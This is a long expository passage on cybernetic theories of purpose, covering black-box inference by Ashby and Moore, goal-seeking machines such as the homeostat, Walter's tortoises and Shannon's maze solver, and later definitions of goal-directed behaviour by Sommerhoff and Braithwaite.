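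Rosenblueth and Wiener described a closed-box problem as one in which the investigator has a fixed number of inputs and outputs but does not know the structure that connects them. In an open-box problem, the investigator also knows the structure. If several closed boxes contained different structures with the same input-output relation, an investigator could tell them apart only by finding new inputs or outputs.

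In "The Role of Models in Science" (1945), Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that all scientific problems begin as closed-box problems and that science progresses by gradually opening the boxes. This is surprising, because "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), which they wrote with Julian Bigelow, had left out internal structure on principle. The two papers are not strictly inconsistent, since the 1943 paper only proposed a classification, and a naturalist can classify animals by what they do while a physiologist studies how they do it. But if science consists in opening boxes, a claim about purpose based on a closed box looks like a first attempt, which whoever opens the box may revise. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener nevertheless wrote that scientists must be able to recognise purpose from the act alone.

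Opening a box, in their account, means adding terminals, the points where an investigator can apply an input or read an output. A meter connected to the wire that carries the servo's error signal gives a new output, and cutting the wire gives a new input. The passive lag has no such wire, so the new terminals distinguish it from the servo, although the two devices respond alike from outside.

An investigator who opens the servo finds three smaller closed boxes, a sensor, a circuit and a motor, each known only by its inputs and outputs. Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted that some compartments would stay closed, often because the investigator had no need to look inside. A structural description of a machine therefore consists largely of behavioural descriptions of its parts and an account of how they are connected. Von Neumann's black-box elements also fit this pattern.

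The line between inside and outside depends partly on where someone has put the terminals, but defining purpose by behaviour is still not equivalent to defining it by internal structure. An observer can establish from outside that a torpedo's course depends on its distance from a ship, but needs a terminal inside the torpedo to establish that some part registers that distance.

### Ashby's record and table

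W. Ross Ashby gave the closed box its fullest treatment in a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby was an English psychiatrist who had built the homeostat, a machine that rearranges its own connections until it becomes stable. He presented black-box theory as dealing with systems that an observer cannot see in full directly. In his most literal example, a secret, sealed bombsight has gone wrong, and someone must decide without opening it whether it is worth repairing.

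Ashby's observer begins by keeping a protocol, a record of inputs and outputs in the order they occur. *The Black Box*, an online retelling of the chapter, gives his example. At 11.18 the observer did nothing and the box hummed steadily at 240 cycles a second. At 11.19 the observer pushed a switch marked K, and the note rose to 480. At 11.20 the observer accidentally pushed a button marked "!", and the box became 20°C hotter.

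With letters for the inputs and outputs, another protocol begins like this:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a | a | a | a | a | b | b | b | a |
| Output | g | j | f | f | f | f | h | h | h |

The observer now looks at what followed each pair of input and output. At time 1 the pair was a and g, and the next output was j, so "a with g leads to j" goes into a second table. Pairs that occurred more than once, such as a with f, always led to the same output. The nine entries give this transition table:

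| Present output | Next output under input a | Next output under input b |
|---|---|---|
| g | j | not tried |
| j | f | not tried |
| f | f | h |
| h | not tried | h |

An observer looking for a goal might notice that under input a the box goes from g through j to f and stays there, and that under b it goes from f to h and stays there. This looks a little like a thermostat whose dial someone has turned, with f as the target for a and h as the target for b. If that is right, switching back to a should return the box from h to f. The protocol ends just after the observer makes that switch, so it doesn't show whether this happens. If the box stays at h instead, input b may have jammed it.

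Ashby held that recoding the protocol in this way can extract everything that anyone can learn about a box from the chosen inputs and outputs. A transition table does not determine how a box is wired, so no protocol does either. Two machines are isomorphic if relabelling the states and inputs turns one machine's table into the other's. A weight on a spring and an electrical circuit can be isomorphic, although the weight moves in one and charge moves in the other.

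Isomorphism limits goal attribution in another way. A room with a thermostat returns to its middle temperature after someone briefly opens a window, and a tank with a float valve returns to its middle level after someone draws off some water. With suitable labels, the two systems can have the same table. The table may support the claim that each system returns to a certain state, but the observer needs a separate key to the labels to learn that one goal concerns warmth and the other concerns water.

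In *Lekton*, McCulloch made a related complaint about later work on automata. He wrote that a person is neither just an abstract mathematical machine nor just matter in motion, and that both descriptions leave out a necessary relation. He meant the relation between a statement, the thing it refers to and something in the speaker's head. Ashby's observer can at least check which outside events the letters stand for, but a table of letters alone omits this relation.

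Ashby also allowed the observer to simplify. One machine is a homomorphic image of another if merging some of the larger machine's states produces the smaller machine's table. A room can have any number of temperatures, for example, but it may be enough to call it too cold, right or too warm. Merging works only if all the states in a group lead to the same group under the same input. If some "too cold" rooms warm up and others go on cooling, the group is too coarse. (In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby used mappings of this kind to argue that a successful regulator must be a model of the system it regulates.)

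A model is also meant to simplify, as Rosenblueth and Wiener had stressed by joking that the best material model for a cat is another cat, or preferably the same cat. Anyone who attributes a goal treats some different outcomes as the same. For example, "the torpedo hit the ship" covers impacts at many places along the hull, and an observer who counts them all as one result has already decided that the exact place doesn't matter.

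### Memory and hidden states

Sometimes the same input and output lead to f on one occasion and to g on another, so the table no longer gives a single result. Ashby's observer can then give up exact prediction and record how often each result occurs, or look for a variable that the protocol left out.

The observer's choice of variables was a major theme in Ashby's earlier book, *Design for a Brain* (1952). *Some commentary on Ashby's cybernetics* (Berrisford, 2019) quotes his definition of a system as a list of variables that the experimenter nominates, as distinct from the real machine. Ashby imagined an observer who sees two independently swinging pendulums only as readings on a panel. By trying different selections of readings, the observer can find which ones form a predictable set.

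Predicting a pendulum's movement takes two readings, because at its lowest point it may be moving left or right. An observer who can see only its position can use its position a moment earlier as the second reading. Similarly, a record of earlier temperatures shows whether a thermostat's furnace is on.

Ashby argued that when part of a system is hidden, the observer can often restore predictability by taking the past into account, which amounts to supposing that the system has a memory. He imagined visiting a friend whose dog cringes in a corner when a car goes by. The behaviour is puzzling until the friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months earlier. Ashby regarded memory as a concept the observer uses to make up for what cannot be seen, although people speak of the dog having a memory as it might have a patch of black hair.

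This complements McCulloch and Pitts's remark to psychiatrists. Someone who could see the dog's whole nervous system could predict the cringing from its present condition, without mentioning the accident. But Ashby went too far if he meant that nothing in the dog corresponds to memory. The accident must have left a lasting difference in the dog, or knowing about it would not help anyone predict the dog's behaviour. Whether that difference is described as a present state or as an effect of an earlier event depends on the observer.

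Goals can be treated in the same way. An observer who has seen a machine rolling about in a dark room turn towards a lamp can say that it was looking for a light, and so predict what it will do next time. Someone who could see the working photocell and its wiring could make the same prediction without mentioning a goal. But people still talk about goals once the box is open, which suggests that goals are more than a substitute for hidden facts. An engineer who knows every wire in a thermostat still says that the dial sets a target, because that conveniently summarises what the wires do.

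### Moore's experiments

In 1956, the year of Ashby's book, the American mathematician Edward Moore published *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. Moore proved theorems about machines with finitely many states, inputs and outputs. At each step the experimenter supplies an input, and the machine moves to a state determined by that input and its previous state. The experimenter cannot see the state, only an output that depends on it, and several states may give the same output.

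One theorem concerns an experimenter who already knows the machine's whole transition table and wants to find out which state it is in. Moore showed that this may be impossible even when an experiment exists to distinguish any two of the states. The following machine, with a lamp as its output, is an example:

| State | Lamp | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
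| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose the lamp is off, so the machine is in A, B or C. If the experimenter enters 0 and the lamp stays off, the machine was in B. If the lamp comes on, the machine was in A or C, but it is now in D either way, and no later test can show which state it started in. Entering 1 has a similar effect, because A and B both lead to C. Either first input therefore destroys evidence that the other would have preserved. Moore compared this to the uncertainty principle in physics.

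If A, B and C were targets that someone could have set before sealing the machine, no test on that one machine would be certain to reveal which it had. With two copies in the same starting state, the experimenter could always find out by entering 0 in one and 1 in the other, but someone studying an individual animal or a captured torpedo usually has no second copy.

Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have given exactly the same results, although some other experiment would distinguish the two. An experimenter who does not know the machine's table therefore cannot identify the machine from a finite record alone.

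Moore also proved that some finite experiment will identify a machine, apart from the names of its states, if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states and knows that the machine can get from any state to any other and that no two states are equivalent in behaviour. This result supports the behavioural method, but the maximum number of states is a fact about the machine's inside. Behaviour alone can establish only a minimum number of states, as with the 1,000 code words.

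The experiment may also be too long to be practical. If two machines have at most n states each and some experiment distinguishes them, then an experiment of at most 2n − 1 steps will do so, but the experimenter has to know both machines' tables to choose it. An experimenter without the tables may face a machine that works like a combination lock. A lock with only five states can respond only to the right four digits in a row, and the experimenter might have to try nearly all 10,000 combinations before it opened.

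### The hidden count and the late change

Two examples show the difference between what no experiment can reveal and what the experiments finished so far have not revealed. A parity counter receives either a pulse or nothing each second and reports whether the number of pulses so far is even or odd. It needs only two states, and each pulse switches it from one to the other.

Another counter has four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each pulse moves it to the next state, and from 3 it goes back to 0. It outputs "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3. If both counters start at zero, their outputs match after every sequence of inputs, because they match at the start and each pulse reverses both. The two-state counter is a homomorphic image of the four-state counter, formed by merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3.

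Suppose a builder turns both counters into something like goal-seekers by adding the same circuit to each. The circuit sends its counter a pulse whenever the counter reports "odd". After any pulse from outside, each machine therefore adds another and returns to "even". A behavioural account that gives one machine a goal must give the other the same goal.

An engineer who opens the machines will find that only one keeps track of whether the count is a multiple of four. This does not give it the further goal of reaching such a multiple, because it rests at 2 just as readily as at 0. So machines can differ in structure without differing in purpose. Anyone who defines purpose by structure has to specify which parts of the structure matter, and the number of states is evidently not enough.

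The four-state counter also illustrates what Rosenblueth and Wiener meant by a new terminal. If someone adds a lamp that lights only in state 0, an observer can easily tell the two counters apart, which no experiment at the original terminals would allow.

Parity counters illustrate Moore's theorem about finite experiments in its simplest form. A counter could report parity correctly for its first 100 inputs and then permanently reverse its reports. It would pass every test of 100 inputs or fewer and fail at input 101. A test of 1,000 inputs would expose this counter, but it would miss one that makes the change after input 1,000.

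The late-changing counter must track both the number of inputs it has received and their parity. This takes one state at the start, two for each of the next 100 steps and two more after the change, or 203 in all. An observer who knew that the box had at most 50 states could rule this machine out. Moore's identification theorem does not cover this machine, because the counter can never return to its earlier states once it has changed. After that point, an experimenter with only one copy cannot go back to test those states.

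The late change is the more troubling example for goal attribution. A machine might pursue a lamp in 100 trials and turn away from it from then on. The 100 trials would be excellent evidence of what the machine had been doing, but they would support a claim about its goal only on the assumption that it keeps working the same way.

All science arguably relies on this assumption. We say that stones fall even though they might stop tomorrow, and an explanation with two states is much simpler than one with 203. This is enough to justify the assumption for stones and most animals, but it works less well for machines, because people often build them with timers and counters. A time lock on a bank vault stays shut on every trial during the night and then opens in the morning. Someone who tested it only at night and preferred the simplest machine that fits the record would wrongly conclude that it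 never opens.

### Wiener's white boxes

McCulloch later recalled a wartime meeting in Princeton where someone posed a puzzle about two imaginary black boxes captured from the Germans. One had exploded when opened, and the group had to decide how to investigate the other. Wiener proposed feeding it white noise, a random signal that contains all frequencies equally. McCulloch thought this would not work, because a stimulus has to be shaped to fit the features that a man or a machine responds to, and he believed von Neumann saw this too.

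Wiener developed his idea into a method, which he described in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*. He contrasted the black box with a white box, a network built to a definite structural plan to produce a chosen relation between input and output. To analyse a black box, an engineer feeds the same noise into it and into a set of white boxes, multiplies the black box's output by each white box's output, and averages the products over time. These averages determine how much each white box contributes to a combined machine that imitates the black box.

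In a simplified example, the input at each step is +1 or −1, chosen by tossing a coin. White box P outputs the present input, white box Q outputs the previous input, and white box R outputs the product of the two. Suppose the black box, unknown to the engineer, outputs twice the present input minus half the product of the present and previous inputs. The engineer multiplies the black box's output by each white box's output at every step and averages the results over a long run. The averages come to 2 for P, 0 for Q, and −0.5 for R. The engineer therefore adds twice P's output to −0.5 times R's, and the sum matches the black box's output at every step.

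The method works here because the three white boxes happen to be enough. If the black box had also responded to the input ten steps earlier, the engineer would have needed another white box to detect that response. McCulloch's doubt about noise also applies, because random digits would open Moore's four-digit lock only about once in 10,000 steps. Judged by the averages from a short run, the lock would almost certainly appear to do nothing. Any imitation made from a counter's first 100 inputs would fail if the counter changed its behaviour after them.

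Wiener was interested in machines that could do the matching themselves. A set of white boxes that automatically adjusted their own contributions would come to behave like any black box connected beside them. He compared this with reproduction, because one machine would pass on its pattern of action to another. The second machine would acquire the first one's behaviour, but its structure could be completely different. In the example, the engineer knows exactly how P and R work but learns nothing about the parts inside the black box.

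An engineer could treat the steering gear of a captured torpedo in this way, by playing noise to its microphones and recording how the rudder moves. If white boxes reproduced these movements accurately enough for every sound the torpedo would meet, a second torpedo fitted with them would chase ships too. On the behavioural account, the copy would have the same goal as the original. On a structural account that requires a part to register the error, the engineer could check the copy's plans for such a part, but would have to open the original to find out whether it has one.

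## Machines built to seek goals

Around 1950 Ashby, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter and the mathematician Claude Shannon each built a machine that seemed to pursue a goal and showed it to other people. Those people saw only the machine's behaviour and, like someone studying a closed box, had to guess at its structure. Because the builders knew the structure and published it, readers can compare a behavioural description of each machine with a structural one and look for the goal in both.

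### The homeostat

Ashby treated staying alive as an engineering problem. In March 1952 he spoke at the ninth Macy conference, one of ten meetings at which engineers, biologists and social scientists discussed cybernetics. He said that an organism survives only while a few "essential variables" stay within physiological limits. Body temperature is one example. He compared these variables to the needles on a ship's control panel, which the engineer has to keep within their proper ranges. On this view, an animal adapts by changing its behaviour until its essential variables are stable.

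The homeostat was Ashby's demonstration. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a thesis on the collapse of cybernetics, reports that Ashby built it from four bomb-control switch kits left over from the war. The University of Illinois Archives date the homeostat's first successful test to March 1948.

Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, described a machine made of four connected units. Each unit has a pivoted magnet on top and sends out a current proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position. This current pushes the magnets of the other three units, so every magnet affects all the others. On its way into each unit, the current passes through two controls, one that sets its direction and one that sets the fraction that gets through. Depending on these settings, the magnets either come to rest at the centre and return there if someone pushes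 one aside, or swing away faster and faster.

Ashby then gave each unit a rotary switch with 25 positions, which set these controls to different values taken from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the switch moves to its next position. It keeps stepping at intervals until the magnet comes back. The four switches together give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The machine tries combinations without calculating which would help, and keeps the first stable one. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable.

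Two simplified units show why the search has to be blind to the merits of any single connection:

x₁' = −x₁ + ax₂

x₂' = −x₂ + bx₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the magnets' distances from the centre, a is the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and b is the effect of unit 1 on unit 2. The magnets settle if ab is less than 1 and run away if it is greater. With a = 2 and b = −2, the product is −4 and they settle. If someone reverses b to 2, the product becomes 4 and they run away. If a switch then changes a to −2, the product returns to −4 and they settle again. So the same value of a, 2, let the magnets settle before the reversal but not after it.

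Ashby did much the same with two real units. He controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and let a switch set the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. When he reversed the first effect, the magnets ran past their limits, and the next position of the switch happened to restore stability. Pushing magnet 2 now moved magnet 1 the opposite way, whereas before the reversal it had moved magnet 1 the same way. When he reversed the first effect again, the switch had to move three times to restore stability.

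Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot, which levels an aeroplane when it rolls. If a mechanic connects the pilot to the wing flaps backwards, it will always make rolls worse. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed the limit, its switches would change settings until one levelled the plane. An observer could see this difference without opening either device. The comparison also exposes a weakness, because the plane has to survive the failed trials. Ashby told the Macy conference that 45 degrees stood for the "lethal" state that the brain must avoid, but the relay that starts the search closes only when the magnet reaches that angle. A real animal would have to start searching well before then.

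In another test Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat became unstable, searched, and found a setting that worked. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, so the new setting had depended on the fibre. Ashby had not planned that setting, which partly answers the critic who says that a machine's purposes are all its engineer's. He had, however, chosen the limit that determined which settings counted as working.

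The homeostat's structure suggests that its goal is to keep each magnet within a limit of 45 degrees, not to return it to the centre. No part detects whether a magnet is at the centre, and a magnet that came to rest at 30 degrees would leave its relay open and its switch still. An observer would probably say that the goal is the central position, since the magnets keep going back there, but could correct this mistake from outside by holding a magnet at different angles and listening for the switch.

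It is harder to say whose goal this is. As Malapi-Nelson notes, Ashby left it to the operator to decide which units stood for the animal and which for its environment. The clicking of unit 1's switch is adaptation if the unit stands for the animal, but a change in the animal's circumstances if it stands for the environment. The wiring is consistent with both descriptions, so although the limit is in the machine, the organism it is supposed to protect exists only in the observer's account.

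### Whether random search is learning

Ashby's audience in 1952 included Julian Bigelow, who had helped write the 1943 paper. Bigelow said the homeostat might be "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". He asked how stumbling on an equilibrium at random resembled what an animal does in a maze. The zoologist Evelyn Hutchinson doubted that an ant looking for sugar searched this way. Ashby answered that he knew of no other way for an organism to find a favourable condition.

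Another zoologist, John Young, objected that learning changes a system's properties and that the homeostat showed no such change. Ashby asked whether an animal behaves differently after learning something. When Bigelow said that it does, Ashby replied, "Well, the homeostat behaves differently."

This answers Young, because the switches end up in new positions and the magnets then respond differently to the same push. But it sets a very low standard for learning, since a lamp also behaves differently after its fuse has blown. Bigelow described a box with a hole in the bottom and a ball bearing inside. If someone keeps banging the box, the bearing eventually falls through, and in Ashby's sense the box has learned. Walter Pitts was right to say that the homeostat was a bit better than that. More banging has no further effect on the box once the bearing is out, whereas the homeostat searches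 again whenever someone upsets its connections.

Ashby's own records support a better objection, which is that the homeostat keeps its present solution but no usable trace of earlier ones. In his simplest test, he connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection, and the machine moved to the next switch position, which worked. He then reversed the connection again, restoring the original arrangement. The original switch position would have worked, but the machine tried three other settings that failed and settled on a fourth. A rat, by contrast, usually relearns a maze faster than it first learned it. An experimenter could discover that the homeostat keeps no such trace without opening the case, by switching the connection back and forth and counting the trials.

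Malapi-Nelson argues that Ashby was only holding the cyberneticians to their own doctrine, and that they then had to accept that the homeostat learns. The first claim is persuasive, because Bigelow had endorsed a method that leaves out internal structure and so could hardly object that a change of behaviour came from the wrong internal process. The quoted exchanges do not fully support the second claim. McCulloch got Bigelow to agree that Shannon's maze machine, which the group had discussed the year before, was a learning device, and McCulloch himself then concluded that the homeostat was one "in just that sense". But Shannon's machine, unlike the homeostat, stores a route that it can use again.

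Bigelow also objected to Ashby's picture of the environment, and this objection mattered more than the one about the word "learning". Ashby assumed that an animal's environment consists of parts that are separable for a time. Bigelow replied that the real environment mostly does not.

If a machine has to get 100 connections right at once, and each has an even chance of being right on any trial, the search will take 2¹⁰⁰ trials on average, or about 10³⁰. If the connections fall into ten independent groups of ten, each group needs about 1,000 trials, and the machine can finish in roughly 10,000. Ashby accepted in *Design for a Brain* that ultrastability alone is inadequate when everything in a system constantly affects everything else. He answered at the conference that variables often stay constant for a while, and so divide a system into parts that can adapt separately. That may be true of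 many environments, but the speed of the search then depends heavily on the world outside the machine. Describing how the homeostat behaves on a laboratory bench, or how it is wired, therefore cannot establish that the same method would work for a kitten in front of a fire.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

Walter nicknamed the homeostat *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine, because, unlike his own machines, it moved only when something disturbed it. While working at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, he built Elmer and Elsie, two small wheeled robots with shells, in about 1948. Six more followed for the Festival of Britain in 1951. Walter (1953) published the circuit in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, using his mock-Latin name for the species, *Machina speculatrix*, the machine that explores.

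Each tortoise has two sense organs, a photocell and a contact that closes when the shell hits something. As Carnegie Mellon's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describes, two valve amplifiers work relays that control a driving motor and a steering motor. Walter kept to two elements to see how much behaviour he could get out of so few. The photocell turns with the steering, so it always faces the way the front wheel points. The light that falls on it determines what the motors do:

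| Light on the photocell | Steering motor | Driving motor |
|---|---|---|
| Dim | full speed | half speed |
| Moderate | off | full speed |
| Very bright | half speed | full speed |

In a dark room, the tortoise rolls in loops while its photocell sweeps round. When the photocell detects a lamp across the room, the steering stops and the tortoise drives towards it. Close to the lamp, the light becomes strong enough to restart the steering, and the tortoise veers off. If it bumps into a chair, the contact makes the amplifiers oscillate, so the tortoise alternately pushes and turns until it gets free.

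A visitor would say that the tortoise looks for a light, goes to it and keeps a comfortable distance. Its circuit has two brightness thresholds, and the tortoise drives straight only when the light falls between them. No part of the circuit measures distance or stores a brightness to compare with the present one. The "comfortable" distance follows from the thresholds and the strength of the lamp. If someone dimmed the lamp, the tortoise should come closer before turning away, and a careful visitor could infer from this that it was responding to brightness rather than distance.

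The tortoise could also recharge itself. Walter put a bright light and a charger in a hutch. While the battery was full, the tortoise turned away at the entrance because the light was too bright. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers became less sensitive, so the same light had the effect of a moderate one and the tortoise drove in. It would enter a lit hutch with no charger just as readily, although an observer might describe it as going home to feed. Walter had paired the light with the charger, and the tortoise had no way to check that the light meant electricity. A rat can be misled in a similar way, since it will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which gives it no energy. Unlike the tortoise, which has only the light, the rat has other ways of finding food when sweetness fails.

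Walter freely applied mental terms such as "discernment" and "self-recognition" to the tortoises. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* reports that he even suggested they had free will, since they sometimes did the unexpected. But a tortoise's unexpected behaviour usually depends on something the onlooker has not noticed. For example, a tortoise between two equal lamps heads for whichever one its photocell sweeps across first, so someone who knew the photocell's starting angle could predict the choice.

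Walter based his claim about self-recognition on how a tortoise behaves in front of a mirror. *W. Grey Walter's Tortoises* explains that the machine carries a small lamp on its head, which goes out whenever the photocell receives enough light. In front of a mirror, the lamp's reflection reaches the photocell and puts the lamp out. The reflection then disappears, so the steering and the lamp come on again, and the cycle repeats, making the tortoise flicker and jig. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* points out that the drawing of this dance in *Scientific American* looks nothing like the regular alternation of approach and avoidance that it was supposed to show. The paper also quotes Walter's statement that the pattern occurs "always and only" when the machine is responding to its own reflection. Walter (1950) wrote in *An Imitation of Life*, the article containing the drawing, that such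 behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness".

Even if the pattern occurs always and only with a reflection, it lets Walter tell when the tortoise is facing a mirror, but it does not follow that the tortoise can tell. Its photocell registers only whether light is dim, moderate or bright, and no part of the circuit compares the timing of that light with that of the tortoise's own lamp. An experimenter could test whether the tortoise recognises itself by recording the flicker of one mirror dance and playing it back from an ordinary lamp. The tortoise would stop and start with the recording, whereas an animal that recognised itself might notice that the light no longer followed its movements.

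Walter's use of behaviour as evidence was reasonable, since the same test could be tried on an animal whose nervous system nobody understands. But the single pattern he chose was too weak to support his conclusion, as the circuit diagram shows. The loop that produces the dance runs from the lamp to the mirror and back into the photocell, so part of it lies outside the machine, and covering the mirror with a cloth would break it.

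### Shannon's maze-solving machine

Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, built two machines that solved mazes. The famous one was a magnetic mouse called Theseus. In *クロード・シャノンの迷路探索機*, a Japanese history of the machines, Sugimoto (2010) points out that Shannon's published paper describes only the earlier one, in which a metal finger felt its way through the maze. Shannon presented this earlier machine at the eighth Macy conference in 1951.

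Shannon's maze has 25 squares in a five-by-five grid, with movable partitions. The goal is a pin that fits into a socket in any square. One motor moves a finger north and south, and another moves it east and west. When the finger hits a partition, it returns to the middle of the square and tries another direction in a fixed order. Shannon told the conference that he had considered adding an element of chance but found a definite rule easier to build. When the finger touches the pin, the motors stop.

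While it explores, the machine stores the direction in which the finger last left each square. Two relays are enough to record one of four directions, so the whole memory takes 50 of the machine's roughly 75 relays. On the next run, the finger follows the stored directions, which lead it from any square it has visited to the goal without a wrong turn.

The stored directions lead to the goal even if the finger went round in circles and into dead ends while exploring, because each new exit from a square replaces the old one. Suppose the finger last left square A on its tenth move and arrived in square B. Unless B contains the goal, the finger must have left B on the eleventh move or later. Each stored direction therefore leads either to the goal or to a square with a later last exit, so someone who follows the directions can never return to the same square and can only end at the goal.

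The argument assumes that the maze stays the same. Suppose four squares, A, B, C and D, form a block, and the stored route runs from A to B to C to D and out to the goal. Someone then closes the exit from D. The finger hits the new partition, tries the other directions and enters A. There it follows the old direction to B, then continues to C, D and back to A. Shannon showed his audience such a loop and called it a vicious circle. When a listener suggested the word "neurosis", he accepted it and said the machine had an "antineurotic circuit".

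This circuit is a counter that returns the machine to exploration after 24 counts without success, and the finger then learns the new maze from scratch. A route that visits each of the 25 squares no more than once has at most 24 moves, so a finger that needs more must have revisited a square. The counter detects only that the run has gone on too long, not the loop or the altered partition, much as the relay in the homeostat detects only that a magnet has moved too far. From outside, the machine appears to give up a plan that has failed. An observer could distinguish a counter from a more sophisticated mechanism by trying loops of different lengths, because a machine with a counter would go round a short loop more times than a long one before returning to exploration.

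Once the machine has learned a maze, the goal appears in two parts of its structure. The stored directions determine where the finger goes, and contact with the pin determines when it stops. No relay records which square contains the goal, so an engineer would have to trace the directions to their end to find it. In an ordinary run the directions lead to the pin, so an observer has no reason to distinguish the two parts. If someone moves the pin to another corner, the finger will still travel to the old square but will not stop there. An observer could then call either the old square or the pin the machine's goal, depending on whether they judge by where the finger heads or where it stops.

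Bigelow asked Shannon what the machine would do if there were no goal in the maze. Shannon replied that it would work out a path through every square and keep repeating it. The finger then has no object to reach, like the light-seeking machine in a dark room. Someone who saw only this run could reasonably conclude that the machine's purpose was to visit every square, until somebody put a pin in the finger's path and it stopped.

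## Later attempts to define goal-directed systems

A pendulum pushed aside swings for a while and comes to rest at the bottom of its arc. Its movement depends on its distance from the bottom, and it returns from either side, so it behaves much as the 1943 definition says a teleological object should. The definition excludes it only by requiring that the object supply its own energy, and Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped that requirement in 1950. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau uses "equilibrium problem" for the task of excluding pendulums, marbles in bowls and the like without also excluding animals and guided missiles. The later definitions differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

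### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff replaced feedback with a relation between an action, its surroundings, an earlier condition and a goal. The earlier condition affects both the action and the surroundings, which together determine whether the goal follows. Sommerhoff called the earlier condition the coenetic variable, from a Greek word for "common", and the goal the focal condition.

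The action is "directively correlated" with the surroundings if the two stay matched over a range of values that the earlier condition could have had. A different value would have changed both, and the new action would have been the one needed to reach the goal in the new surroundings. Mismatched pairs of action and surroundings would not have led to the goal.

Suppose an aircraft circles an anti-aircraft gun at a constant distance, and its bearing from the gun increases by 3 degrees a second. A radar reads the bearing, the gun takes one second to turn and fire, and the shell takes four seconds to arrive. The aircraft moves 3 degrees before the gun fires and another 12 while the shell is in the air. The gun must therefore point 15 degrees ahead of the reading.

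| Radar reading | Aircraft's bearing at firing | Gun's bearing at firing | Aircraft's bearing when the shell arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 13° | 25° | 25° |
| 20° | 23° | 35° | 35° |
| 30° | 33° | 45° | 45° |

The aircraft's bearing at the time of the reading is the coenetic variable, and a hit is the focal condition. Each row gives a hit. If the gun pointed at 25° when the aircraft was at 23°, the shell would miss by 10°. A gun fixed at 25° would also hit in the first case, but only by luck. It would have no directive correlation because its bearing would not change with the aircraft's.

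Sommerhoff's definition helps with a puzzle from the 1943 paper, in which a machine set to strike a luminous object counts as purposeful but an aimed gun does not. If a gunner watches the aircraft and swings the barrel, the barrel's bearing depends, through the gunner, on the aircraft's earlier position. The gun and gunner together satisfy the definition, as do the machine and the person who sets it, but neither device satisfies it when nobody is aiming.

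Sommerhoff's definition doesn't require the gun to receive any information about the result. It therefore covers a snake's strike and an actuator that senses each push and cancels it without measuring its own position. He applied the same relation to learning and evolutionary adaptation, where the time between the earlier condition and the goal is much longer. His definition is wider than the feedback criterion, but this makes sense because a snake that aims well and a torpedo that corrects its course both fit their actions to where the target will be.

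An observer can test for directive correlation without knowing how the gun works, but a record of what it did is not enough. One engagement gives one row of the table. To fill in the others, someone has to fly the aircraft past at different bearings and clamp the gun in the wrong position to show that it then misses. The definition therefore depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. The observer must also choose the goal and the range of circumstances to consider. Ashby restated the idea in set theory in his notebooks of 1958 and 1959, which an online archive indexes under *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*.

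We can apply the definition to a pendulum by treating the push as the earlier condition, the bob's displacement as the surroundings and gravity's pull along the arc as the action. The push changes both the displacement and the pull, and the pull always has the direction needed to bring the bob back. Someone can create a mismatch in the gun's case by clamping it at 25° with the aircraft at 23°, but nobody can hold the bob at 30° from the vertical and have gravity pull as if it were at 10°. The pendulum therefore meets Sommerhoff's definition unless the definition requires such mismatches to be physically possible.

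### Braithwaite's plasticity

The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), based his account on the range of circumstances in which a system reaches a goal. From a given starting state, the conditions around a system help determine the chain of events that follows. Braithwaite defined the system's variancy as the set of conditions under which this chain ends in the goal, and called the system's behaviour plastic if the set has more than one member.

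Macfarlane's rats, for example, learned to swim through a maze and then waded through it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes Sommerhoff's 1974 conclusion from a similar case that to list an animal's responses is "to list the goals rather than the movements". In Braithwaite's terms, the rats' variancy includes both versions of the maze. The change from swimming to wading does not itself count towards their plasticity, because he thought plasticity consisted in the variety of circumstances, not the variety of means.

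The variancy also explains how people can predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. Suppose a torpedo can reach a ship in any current up to 4 knots, and no current in the area exceeds 3 knots. Someone who knows this can predict that the torpedo will reach the ship without knowing which way it will turn.

Braithwaite held that one can either deduce a variancy from causal laws and knowledge of the mechanism or infer it from earlier successes in similar conditions. He thought that explanation by goals was valuable mainly when the variancy was inferred, because someone who can already deduce each movement learns little from being told the goal. His definition therefore suits a closed box. A variancy includes conditions that never occur, so the definition concerns counterfactual behaviour, but past outputs can still be evidence for the variancy.

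The pendulum easily passes this test. It comes to rest from any angle on either side, and in any wind that eventually drops. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from every point on the rim. Their variancies may well be wider than a rat's, so setting a higher minimum for plasticity would not exclude them.

One could accept the result and say that pendulums have goals. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel objected, in a passage that Bedau quotes, that the concept would then be superfluous because it would apply to nearly every process. Bedau adds that a faulty system would count as directed at the wrong goal. A thermostat with a bent contact might hold a room at 26 degrees with its dial at 20, and its goal, judged by plasticity, would be 26. A defender of the behavioural view can accept Bedau's point, because the thermostat does keep the room at 26 whatever its owner intended. Nagel's objection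 is harder to answer, because people use the word "goal" to distinguish rats from marbles.

### Nagel's independent variables

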